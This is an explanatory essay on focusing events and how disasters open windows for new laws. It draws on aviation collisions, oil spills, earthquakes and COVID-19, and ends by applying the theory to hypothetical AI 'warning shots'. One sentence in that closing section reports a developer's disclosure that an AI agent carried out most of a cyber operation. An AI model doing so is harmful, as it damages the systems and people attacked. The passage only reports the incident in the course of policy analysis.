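# Focusing events and disaster-driven lawmaking for new technologies

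## What a focusing event is

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of almost at once, and that draws their attention to a problem. Common examples are plane crashes, oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents. Political scientists use the term to explain why legislators often do little about a danger that specialists have known about for years, then pass a law soon after a disaster. The idea is part of the study of agenda setting, where the agenda is the set of problems that lawmakers are seriously considering at a given time. This set is always much smaller than the set of problems that exist.

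### The Grand Canyon collision and the Act of 1958

On the morning of 30 June 1956, two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart, a TWA flight for Kansas City and a United flight for Chicago. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) official account of the accident, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, their routes crossed near the Grand Canyon, but at planned altitudes 2,000 feet apart. The TWA crew then asked to climb from 19,000 to 21,000 feet. Air traffic control refused because the United flight was using that height, but approved a second request, to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. That clearance put the flight under visual flight rules, which made pilots responsible for spotting other aircraft and gave controllers no duty to keep them apart. Both planes ended up at 21,000 feet, outside controlled airspace, and collided. A controller in Salt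 Lake City had received position reports from both about eighteen minutes earlier, but the rules did not require a warning. All 128 people on the two planes died.

The danger was already known in the field. A 1955 government study, the Harding Report, had found that the need for better air traffic management had become critical. *Air Law*, a *Michigan Law Review* note on the 1958 Act, records that President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis in February 1956 to draw up a plan. According to the FAA's historical chronology (2022), House hearings on the federal role in aviation opened on 25 June 1956, five days before the collision. The chronology also lists 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955 (the agency's accident page gives 80). None of them involved two large airliners.

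After the collision, Congress opened more hearings. *America 250* (Ronan 2026) quotes Representative Oren Harris telling a newsreel interviewer that the public was "shocked by this terrible tragedy". Curtis delivered his final report in May 1957, warning of "a crisis in the making" and proposing an independent agency to run the airspace for both civil and military aircraft. That August, Congress created a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and on 20 May a military trainer hit a Capital Airlines plane over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency on 21 May. By 22 May it had 33 cosponsors, and Harris had introduced the same text in the House. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, three months after the bill was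 introduced and nearly twenty-six months after the Grand Canyon collision.

Saying that a crash produced an agency is roughly right but leaves a lot out. The theory is mostly an attempt to put the missing parts in order.

### Three streams, a window and an entrepreneur

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the US government, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues recount in *During Disaster* (2021). He described policymaking as three parallel, mostly independent streams of activity.

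The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. Officials learn of them through indicators (such as a count of midair collisions), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. In aviation, several reports had urged a common system for civil and military traffic before Curtis designed an agency to run one. The politics stream covers who holds office, what organised interests want, and what officials take the public mood to be. The politics of aviation had also changed by 1958. The board of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, had voted in November 1957 to support an independent federal agency.

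A policy window is the short period in which a problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide, so that a law can pass. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneur for a person or group that promotes a favoured solution and attaches it to a problem when a window opens. Monroney fits the description closely. In the spring of 1956, before the Grand Canyon collision, his subcommittee held hearings on the charge that the Department of Commerce was neglecting the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which then ran air traffic control. He also almost certainly began writing his bill before 20 May 1958.

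An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the version of Herweg and colleagues (2015), a problem and a solution are joined in an agenda window to produce a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it is adopted. Øvald (2024) argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act. The aviation case looks more like Øvald's version. The 1957 law created a board that would expire in June 1960 and stated that a plan for an independent aviation authority should reach Congress by 15 January 1959. Congress had therefore half-promised the new agency eight months before the collisions of 1958. The collisions may have sped up the law by a few months, or they may have turned the promise into a statute. The FAA's chronology describes them as spurring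 action "already underway", while *Air Law* gives them more credit for getting Congress's attention. The record can't settle how much they mattered, because it can't show what Congress would have done without them.

### From Kingdon's loose definition to Birkland's strict one

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", and the personal experience of a policymaker. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Under this definition, a senator's illness counts as much as an earthquake, and it is hard to say what would not count. Other theories are looser still. Scholars of punctuated equilibrium, the finding that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once, have treated important court rulings as shocks of the same kind.

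In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For this he needed a measurable way to identify focusing events by their own features. His definition has five parts.

A focusing event is sudden. Its timing surprises everyone, so nobody in the policy field can plan a campaign around the date, as they could with a protest march or an election. It is also relatively rare, though rarity depends on what you count. Midair collisions happened about once a month in the early 1950s, but none in those years involved two big airliners, as the Grand Canyon collision did.

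A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, yet it became one of the best-known events in the literature because it suggested that the next accident could be worse. The harm also falls, or could fall, on a definable place or on a community of interest, meaning people who have something in common other than their address, such as airline passengers. Driving kills more people than flying, but aviation produces more focusing events, partly because the deaths in a plane crash happen in one place on one day.

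Finally, the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Specialists see statistics first and can decide how, or whether, to present them, but the officials in charge get no such head start with a wreck in a canyon.

The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some enormous events. DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against it when the disease had killed more than two million people. They found that the pandemic had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media but did not meet the definition, because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it did not strike a particular place.

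Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because, if an event counted as focusing only when it changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change the agenda would be true by definition and would explain nothing. He selects events by the five features, then checks which ones had an effect. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference paper, calls the theory "entirely retrodictive" because no one can know how focal an event was until its effects show over time. His own work looked for effects in the two years after each event. Many disasters turn out to have little effect. In 1949, a midair collision at Arlington involving an Eastern Air Lines DC-4 killed 55 people, yet the Civil Aeronautics Administration's appropriations fell in the early 1950s.

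The same paper retracts part of the original theory. Birkland had assumed that an event clarifies what went wrong and so narrows the argument about what to do, a view he now considers too mechanical. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation policy dealt with passenger screening and cockpit doors, as one might have expected, but advocates also brought in a wide range of older proposals, from bomb detectors to checks on airport staff. An event guarantees attention at most. The focus of that attention depends on who is ready to explain the event and how persuasive they are.

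### Why attention does not last

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), published twelve years before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" to describe how public concern rises and fades. In the first, "pre-problem" stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. In the second, a dramatic series of events, or something else, brings "alarmed discovery" and great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would require, in money and in sacrifices by large groups who benefit from things as they are. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening, and others get bored. By this time another issue has usually reached the discovery stage. In the fifth, the problem sits in a "twilight realm", where interest occasionally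 revives.

He thought the cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting in themselves. Air traffic control in the 1950s fits all three conditions fairly well. Few passengers were ever in a collision, and both crews had left the controlled airways that morning for the ordinary commercial reason that the direct route was shorter.

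The cycle explains why windows are short. A law is easiest to pass after the public becomes alarmed about a problem and before it realises what a solution would cost. Supporters of change therefore hurry to tie their proposal to the event, while opponents, as Birkland points out, try to slow things down until the argument is about costs. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and named specific spills, while oil companies appeared less often and talked about spills in general.

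Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own impressions and offered no counts. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for this activity, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. But in the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Downs had expected something like this, since he noted that institutions founded during the burst of interest almost always persist.

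Their data are grouped by decade, so they can't show whether a window lasts three months or three years. Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs never made clear whether the public realises the costs before a law passes or after. If people realise the costs beforehand, the law probably won't pass. If they realise them afterwards, the law and its agency already exist, with staff and a budget, and will outlast the public concern that produced them. The Federal Aviation Agency is an example of the second case, and it still exists under a slightly different name.

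### Attention, enactment and learning

Talk of a disaster that "changed everything" tends to run together three results that can occur separately: more attention, a new law, and learning.

Attention is the easiest effect of a focusing event to measure. DeLeo and colleagues count mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*. But attention often doesn't lead to new policy. School shootings in the United States regularly capture the agenda and seldom change policy, partly because advocates on each side flood the debate with their own account of the cause to crowd out the others. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that when Congress did legislate after such shootings, it chose harsher penalties and money for school security, which were within its power. The press and Congress had debated a much wider range of causes.

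DeLeo and colleagues are clear that passing a law after an event does not prove that the government has learned from it. By learning they mean that policymakers apply new information and ideas to their decisions. Following Peter May (1992), they separate instrumental learning, about whether existing policy tools work, from social learning, about what the problem is and what causes it. Many laws passed after disasters involve neither, and simply send more money to existing bodies. Sometimes the order of events shows that a law did not draw on lessons from an inquiry. The commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004. Congress had passed the USA Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security long before that report, so the inquiry cannot have taught Congress what to put in the Act. The political right had wanted many of the Act's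 provisions for years. That doesn't prove the provisions wrong, because people may learn something before a disaster and get to use it only afterwards, which is more or less what happened with Curtis's plan.

Researchers can look for learning directly in the aviation record. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents and wrote the safety rules, concluded that the Grand Canyon pilots "did not see each other in time". Its report made no recommendations and accepted that pilots would go on relying on their eyes until technology improved. Funds for airway facilities rose quickly, from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957, but the flight rules changed little at first. In December 1957 the Civil Aeronautics Administration designated all airspace above 24,000 feet as controlled, but in clear weather pilots could still choose to fly there without a controller keeping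 them apart from other aircraft. On 28 May 1958, eight days after the Maryland collision, the Board first allowed the Administration to designate high-altitude routes on which every flight needed a controller's prior approval, whatever the weather.

That was the real change of mind about what caused collisions, and the Board made it under its old powers, three months before Eisenhower signed the Act. The Act mattered later because it gave a single agency the authority to extend such control. Collisions still happened after it passed, and in December 1960 a United jet and a TWA Constellation collided over New York, killing 134 people.

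## When an incident opens a window for new rules

Many events have all five features in Birkland's definition but change very little. To find out why, he compared four kinds of disaster in *After Disaster*, relying heavily on congressional testimony, which shows who spoke after an event and what issues they raised.

### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, named five variables that should explain how much attention a disaster gets. One is media coverage. Two describe the disaster's size, which are its impact in deaths and damage and its scope, meaning the number of people or the area affected. The two political variables are how many people and groups mobilise to discuss the disaster and the tone of their comments on existing policy.

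If size settled the matter, the great hurricanes should have left as much law behind them as the great earthquakes. They left far less. California passed the Field Act, on the safety of school buildings, in the year of the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 it adopted laws on building near faults, on hospitals and on instruments to record strong shaking, and in 1975 it set up a Seismic Safety Commission. Birkland could find only one hurricane with a comparable effect on state law, Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. (He was speaking in April 2005, four months before Katrina.)

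His main explanation is that a large professional community worked on earthquakes and only a small one on hurricanes. Seismologists founded a society in 1906, structural engineering developed as a distinct discipline from the 1930s, and by the 1970s the scientists had allies in Washington, including President Carter's science adviser Frank Press. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 and a wind-hazard programme modelled on it in 2004. The testimony shows the same contrast. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about disaster relief. When they had no particular event in mind, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, while earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing the hazard.

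Birkland lists other differences between hurricanes and earthquakes. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, so people learn to evacuate, but earthquakes come without warning and cause more dread. Large earthquakes have also repeatedly hit the same state. Engineers can strengthen buildings against shaking, while protecting a coast from hurricanes often means restricting where people build, which is unpopular. With only two hazards to compare, nobody can say how much each difference matters.

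Neither field had a mass movement. Birkland calls both "policy without publics", meaning that technical experts dominate the debate and few ordinary people take part. By contrast, organised groups were already fighting over oil spills and nuclear power before the major accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill strengthened one side of the fight over oil spills, and Birkland credits it with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, in a field whose politics were highly polarised before the accident. Organised advocates therefore don't guarantee a law, and they seem to help most when the event weakens the side that has been blocking one.

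### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well beneath it leaked for 87 days. A federal court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, about twelve times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

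Congress did much less after the 2010 spill. The House passed a bill on offshore drilling that July, but the Senate never voted on it. Senators also tried and failed to raise the cap on an offshore operator's liability for damages, which the 1990 Act had set at $75 million on top of clean-up costs. The main statute to come out of the disaster, the RESTORE Act of 2012, sends 80 percent of the spill's civil water-pollution penalties to the Gulf region but does little to prevent another spill.

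The 1990 Act itself is probably part of the explanation. In 1989 the country had no comprehensive federal law on who pays for a spill, and Congress had been arguing about one since the mid-1970s, largely over whether federal rules should override state rules. That year's spill made further delay embarrassing, and Congress already had a proposal it could pass. By 2010 the liability rules, the clean-up fund and the planning requirements already existed. BP promised to pay beyond the liability cap and put $20 billion into a compensation fund, which somewhat weakened the argument for raising the cap. The executive branch could also act without Congress. The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for several months, issued new safety rules and broke up the agency that had regulated the rigs.

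Party politics also played a part, as the Senate's drilling bill got caught up in a wider fight over energy and climate a few months before the midterm elections. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison is evidence against a simple link between the size of a disaster and the amount of law that follows. It also suggests that counting statutes is a poor way to measure the response, since some of the most important changes of 2010 were administrative.

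### One event or several

Other spills followed the *Exxon Valdez* while Congress was still working on its bill. In June 1989, vessels spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel within about a day of each other, and in February 1990 a tanker fouled beaches in southern California.

This fits a finding from O'Donovan's (2017) work on policy after floods, summarised by DeLeo and colleagues. One-off events tend not to open a policy window. Windows open when people have accumulated experience of the problem that the events reveal, and the experience of nearby jurisdictions may count too. The earthquake record supports this fairly well. California passed two earthquake laws in 1986, after a disaster in Mexico City the year before. Even the Field Act, which looks like a response to one earthquake, came eight years after a destructive one in Santa Barbara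 had persuaded local people that building codes needed to cover shaking. In aviation, the permanent agency came after three collisions.

On this view, the last event in a series gets credit that belongs partly to the earlier ones. Lawmaking is also harder to predict, because nobody can say in advance how many events it will take to produce new rules.

The broadest test of the idea that disasters prompt policy change did not support it. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had reported progress under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each country scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers compared the change in average scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses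 in the earlier period, all relative to what was normal for that country. Most countries (63) reported improvement, but neither the frequency nor the severity of disasters predicted it, and the weak relationship that did appear was slightly negative. Policy barely changed in either Australia, where deaths from floods and storms ran at nearly three times the long-run average, or Canada, where they were below half of it.

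This result warrants caution because governments were grading themselves, four years may be too short for a law to pass, and every country in the sample had already promised to improve, whether or not it had a disaster. An average over 85 countries can also hide cases where a disaster mattered a great deal. Chile and Japan are both rich and suffered comparably unusual disasters, yet Chile reported one of the larger improvements and Japan almost none. The study is strong evidence against the claim that disasters generally produce better policy, but it provides little evidence on whether some disasters do so under the right conditions.

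Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of 15 extreme weather events in American communities that suggests what the conditions might be. Communities that adopted forward-looking policies had all suffered a high-impact event, meaning many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. Such an event was necessary but not enough by itself. Democratic-leaning communities also needed focused media coverage, and Republican-leaning ones had also recently lived through other uncommon weather. The Republican-leaning result is consistent with the accumulation finding.

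Very severe disasters may work against prevention. In *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built a mathematical model of climate policy in which a disaster makes voters more worried, because they treat a recent event as stronger evidence about the future than it is. Their worry raises demand for action. But the disaster also destroys output, which leaves less money and makes each unit of emissions reduction more costly to a government. When the damage is large and the government is impatient, the loss of resources outweighs the worry, and policy weakens when public concern is highest. Galanis and colleagues say this contradicts the usual account of focusing events, in which a bigger disaster leads to more action. Their result follows from assumptions about budgets, so it applies best to a disaster that cripples an economy. It wouldn't explain Deepwater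 Horizon, which did great harm to the Gulf coast but little to the federal government's ability to legislate.

### COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks

Researchers rarely have a common measure for comparing very different events. DeLeo and colleagues tried to build one for infectious disease. They counted how often COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu and Ebola appeared in the *Congressional Record* and in *New York Times* stories in each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then estimated how the counts rose with the number of human cases worldwide, using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. To make the diseases comparable, they measured each disease's cases in standard deviations, which reflect how much its case numbers usually varied.

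| Outbreak | Cases in one standard deviation | Coefficient, *Congressional Record* | Coefficient, *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 1,729,000 | 0.706 | 3.394 |
| SARS | about 685 | 0.160 (weak evidence) | 0.317 |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | about 1,526 | 0.119 (not significant) | 0.394 |
| Avian influenza | about 8 | 0.318 | 0.146 (not significant) |

DeLeo and colleagues read the COVID-19 coefficients as an increase of almost 70 percent in *Record* entries and more than 300 percent in newspaper stories for each standard deviation increase in cases. Models of this kind normally use a logarithmic scale, on which the coefficients of 0.706 and 3.394 would mean that entries roughly double and stories multiply about thirtyfold. Because the estimates draw on only nine months of the pandemic, neither reading deserves much weight as a precise figure, and the ranking is more informative.

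The table shows a surprising result for avian influenza: eight additional cases, nearly all of them far from the United States, were associated with about a third more entries in the *Record*. The 2009 swine flu pandemic made hundreds of thousands of people sick, yet its effect on Congress was too weak to distinguish from chance. Bird flu alarmed legislators because it might become much more dangerous if it began spreading between people. Birkland's definition covers such cases because it includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm.

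DeLeo and colleagues do not call COVID-19 sudden because officials knew about it nearly a week before the public did, and much longer before most people. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January 2020, the *New York Times* first covered the outbreak on 6 January, and widespread coverage began only in February and March.

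Congress still enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, and the first, worth $8.3 billion, was signed two days after it was introduced. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care, but that none tried to prevent the next pandemic. They conclude that indicators and focusing events are two ends of a continuum. When case counts climb fast enough, the public and officials begin to treat them as one event, and if that event lasts, it can open several windows in turn. The strict definition is therefore too narrow to predict which events draw attention. It may do better at predicting which events lead to preventive laws, although nine months was too short to tell.

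### Attention that leads nowhere

School shootings draw attention but lead to little change in the law, and their politics resemble those of nuclear power. In both cases, a new event gives each side more to say, but few people switch sides.

Public attention may be getting harder to win. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest fell significantly during the pandemic and did not recover. The researchers blame political polarisation and the flood of information and misinformation that came with COVID-19, and argue that people have become less responsive to the stories advocates tell about disasters.

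The drop is notable, but the evidence does not establish the explanation. Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ a lot in where they land and how much they destroy. People may also look for news in different places than they did before 2020. And Google searches measure public interest, which did not drive earthquake policy in Birkland's account. A field with strong experts might still get a law passed after losing public attention.

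### Predicting whether an AI warning shot would work

People who work on AI governance use the term "warning shot" for a harmful event, short of a catastrophe that ends humanity, that might persuade governments to act against greater dangers from AI. Some advocates of an immediate halt to more powerful general AI have drawn up a list of eight conditions that such an event would have to meet:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
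- Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm arrives over a short time, so that people experience it as a moment and don't get used to it gradually.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what the audience thought plausible.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Backlash: it creates hostility to further AI development.
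- Response availability: a worked-out policy exists, with well-placed people to argue for it.

The advocates apply the list to several scenarios and are pessimistic. An engineered pandemic would be sudden and visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI helped design the pathogen, and people would likely respond by using more AI in medicine. Dramatic military uses of AI would probably make governments want more of it. A cyberattack on infrastructure would be easier to link to AI, and the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, which led to fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States, showed that people notice when a service they depend on stops. But companies would answer that defenders need AI too. The advocates conclude that a useful warning shot may never come and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

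Several items on the list match the research on disasters. The items sudden, visceral and, in part, unexpected are close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues say that suddenness and claims that nobody could have foreseen an event consistently make it more influential. Timeliness has no real counterpart in that research, because Congress can still legislate about oil spills after the next one.

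Other items on the list fit the record badly. The Grand Canyon collision caused no general hostility to flying, and even the airlines' trade body came to support the new agency. A law that stops a technology requires backlash, but most laws passed after disasters try to make the technology safer. An AI incident that caused little backlash could still lead to licensing, incident reporting or security standards, and the list's creators would count it as a failure.

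The demand that an incident be unexpected also fits poorly with O'Donovan's evidence that a series of incidents often does what a single shock can't, perhaps because a second similar event is hard to dismiss as bad luck. The advocates worry that people will get used to a series of small incidents, which could well happen. The list's creators do accept that governance might come in many steps, with several warning shots along the way.

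The most serious gap in the advocates' scoring is response availability, meaning whether a proposal exists and people are ready to push it. They include it in their list but don't score it because it doesn't depend on the type of event. Yet earthquakes differed most from hurricanes in this respect, as did 1989 from a normal year in Congress. Without it, the scores can't be used to tell which scenario would lead to law.

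A long list of necessary conditions makes any scenario look unpromising. If each of eight conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, all eight would be met only about 17 percent of the time. But the conditions overlap (a sudden event is usually unexpected as well), and an event that is strong on some may make up for weakness on others. Nobody has yet scored past disasters on these eight conditions and compared the scores with what legislatures did. Until somebody does, the list can suggest good questions to ask about a scenario, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

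### What a new technology lacks

Most of the evidence so far comes from established industries with established regulators. When two airliners collided in 1956, one agency already existed to investigate, another ran air traffic control, and engineers, pilots and airlines had organisations that could testify. A new technology may have few such institutions.

An agency with broad powers can respond to an accident without new legislation, as the Interior Department did in 2010, and this relieves the pressure on legislators. Where no agency has the authority to respond, legislators face that pressure directly, which may make a statute more likely. But they must then write rules without the staff, accident records and technical standards that an agency would have built up, and decide who will enforce them.

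Advocates also take time to organise. Seismologists needed seventy years to get from a professional society to a national programme. AI already has advocates, including the creators of the warning-shot list, but some worry mainly about losing control of future systems and others about harms from present ones. An incident that supports one group's concerns may do little to advance another's proposal. If the field divides into hostile camps, it will resemble nuclear power policy in 1979 more than earthquake policy in 1971.

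Causes are also harder to settle. After any accident, the responsible firm offers its own explanation. Birkland, drawing on work with Nath, noted that explanations of the *Exxon Valdez* spill included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The fast-food chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for an outbreak of food poisoning, and the airline ValuJet blamed its contractor for a fatal crash. In those cases, though, the public could at least see that a ship, a hamburger or an aeroplane was involved. Nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part in the cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. Even where AI clearly played a part, responsibility could fall on the developer, the company that deployed the system, the person who misused it or the victim for weak security, and lawmakers would need a different law for each.

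Everyone learns of a wreck or an oil slick at about the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but the developer of an AI system may be the first to know of its misuse, because the clearest traces may be in the developer's own logs. In November 2025, the public learned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that an AI agent had carried out most of a cyber operation, which the firm had already acted to disrupt. Anthropic could decide when to publish and how to describe the operation, and it used the disclosure to argue that the same abilities are crucial for defence.

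A developer in this position resembles the health officials of January 2020 more than the airlines of 1956. Insiders knew about COVID-19 first, but it still drew enormous attention once everyone could see the harm. Many AI incidents may never become that visible. A legal duty to report would help reveal them, as a crash site does in aviation, but legislators would have to pass it before the incidents happen.

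## Why policy changes in bursts

The funding, rules and agency that followed midair collisions in the United States nearly all came between 1956 and 1958, although regulators could have tightened the flight rules a little each year before then. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have studied this pattern of long stability and sudden change for decades and explained it in two ways. Their 1993 book focuses on who controls an issue, while their later work, with many collaborators, focuses on how hard it is for any government to respond to a problem in proportion to its size.

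### How a small group loses control of an issue

Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) sets out the 1993 theory in detail. The theory starts with a policy monopoly, a small set of officials, legislators and interest groups who make the decisions on a subject and agree about what the problem is. A monopoly needs an institutional structure that limits who can take part and a powerful idea that justifies the arrangement. That idea forms the core of the policy image, the way people understand and discuss the policy.

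Members of a policy monopoly benefit when outsiders take no interest in their subject, so they present it as technical, or as a problem already solved except for the details. Governments can hardly govern without such arrangements, because a minister who concentrates on one issue has to leave the others to specialists. The specialists mostly adjust what they agreed before, so policy changes little.

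American nuclear power is one of the main cases in the book. After the Second World War, people associated it with cheap electricity, clean air and independence from imported oil. The Atomic Energy Commission, industry experts and a few congressional committees ran the policy, and few outsiders paid attention.

A monopoly comes under threat when its image turns negative. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about nuclear safety. Opponents can usually draw attention to different facts without having to disprove the claims behind the old image. In Cairney's example, governments support tobacco when they think of it as an industry and restrict it when they think of it as a health problem. Defenders of an existing policy can still usually make a good argument that it has stood the test of time and that any large change is risky. Baumgartner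 (2012) suggests that large change becomes likely when events discredit the existing policy just as a strong set of new ideas is gaining acceptance.

The next step is a change of venue. A venue is an institution with the authority to decide the issue, such as a congressional committee, a court or a state government. Groups that keep losing in one venue look for another that is more likely to side with them, which political scientists call venue shopping. Environmental groups unhappy with a federal regulator's decisions appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved in the issue before. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave such groups better access to the courts. Critics of nuclear power used the public hearings on reactor licences, and a growing number of congressional committees took up the subject.

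Attention then draws more attention. Each new venue brings in people who see the issue differently, their views change its image, and the new image interests more people. Journalists looking for a fresh angle add to the effect. Eventually senior politicians take over the issue from the specialists, and policy changes sharply. The new rules and agencies then become established, and a new policy monopoly may form around them.

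A disaster can help at any of these steps, but the theory doesn't require one. Baumgartner and Jones write that disasters are sometimes dramatic symbols of problems already rising to national attention. In nuclear power, the process had been under way for about a decade before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Cairney also warns against equating a burst of change with a single event, because an event may set off a process that lasts for years.

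The theory is easiest to apply after a monopoly has collapsed. Before then, a secure monopoly and a fragile one can look much the same, because little is happening in public in either case. A handful of case studies also can't show how common such jumps are, which the later work tries to find out by counting.

### Friction and the threshold

Friction means the obstacles that keep institutions from responding to a problem in proportion to its size. Some are constitutional, such as the need for majorities in both houses of Congress and a president's signature. Others come from limited attention, because officials can't act on a problem they haven't noticed.

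Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, compared lawmaking to earthquakes. Forces deep in the earth constantly push tectonic plates against each other, but friction holds them almost still until they slip a long way at once. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, emphasise that a violent earthquake results from pressure built up over time and needs no extra push at the moment it happens. By analogy, officials under-respond to a problem while it stays below some threshold of urgency. Once it passes the threshold, they rush to make up for past neglect and may overcorrect.

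Suppose that pressure for a new safety law rises by 1 each year as a technology spreads, and that legislators act only when the total goes above 10. An accident adds 4, but only in the year it happens, because the public then loses interest. Accidents happen in years 3 and 7.

| Year | Lasting pressure | Added by accident | Total | Change in law with a threshold of 10 | Change in law with steady adjustment |
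|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

After the accident in year 3, the total is only 7 and nothing passes. In year 7 an identical accident takes the total to 11, and legislators clear the whole seven-year backlog in a single law. The outcomes differ because a larger backlog had built up by year 7. Without the second accident, the total would have gone above 10 in year 11, so the accident brought the law forward by four years.

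The steady legislature in the last column also makes 7 units of change by year 7, in seven small steps, and has no backlog for an accident to release. The legislature with the threshold may make more than 7 units of change. If its members respond to the 11 units of pressure they feel in year 7, rather than the 7 that will last, they will pass a larger law than the continuing problem justifies.

American Social Security changed in a similar way without an accident. Congress made major amendments to the programme in 1939. Over the next decade Presidents Roosevelt and Truman pressed for expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress made only two very small changes, covering some merchant seamen in 1943 and, in 1946, the survivors of veterans killed in the war. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised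 benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Spending, which had grown by 3 percent in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25 percent in the next and 37 percent in the one after.

Real thresholds vary, unlike the fixed 10 in the example. They fall when a problem resembles one that officials already care about. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Institutional Friction in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2006), an early draft of the comparative study, noted that American advocates had relabelled many loosely related issues as homeland security because that was where the money was going. Thresholds rise when a war or an economic crisis dominates attention. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) examined 13 European countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that economic crises made bursts rarer but more extreme in policy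 areas far from the economy. A disaster in one field may therefore delay a law in another and make it more far-reaching when it passes.

Friction also helps explain why agencies outlast the public concern that produced them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that government attention rises and falls, but that the falls tend to be less extreme.

### Testing for bursts

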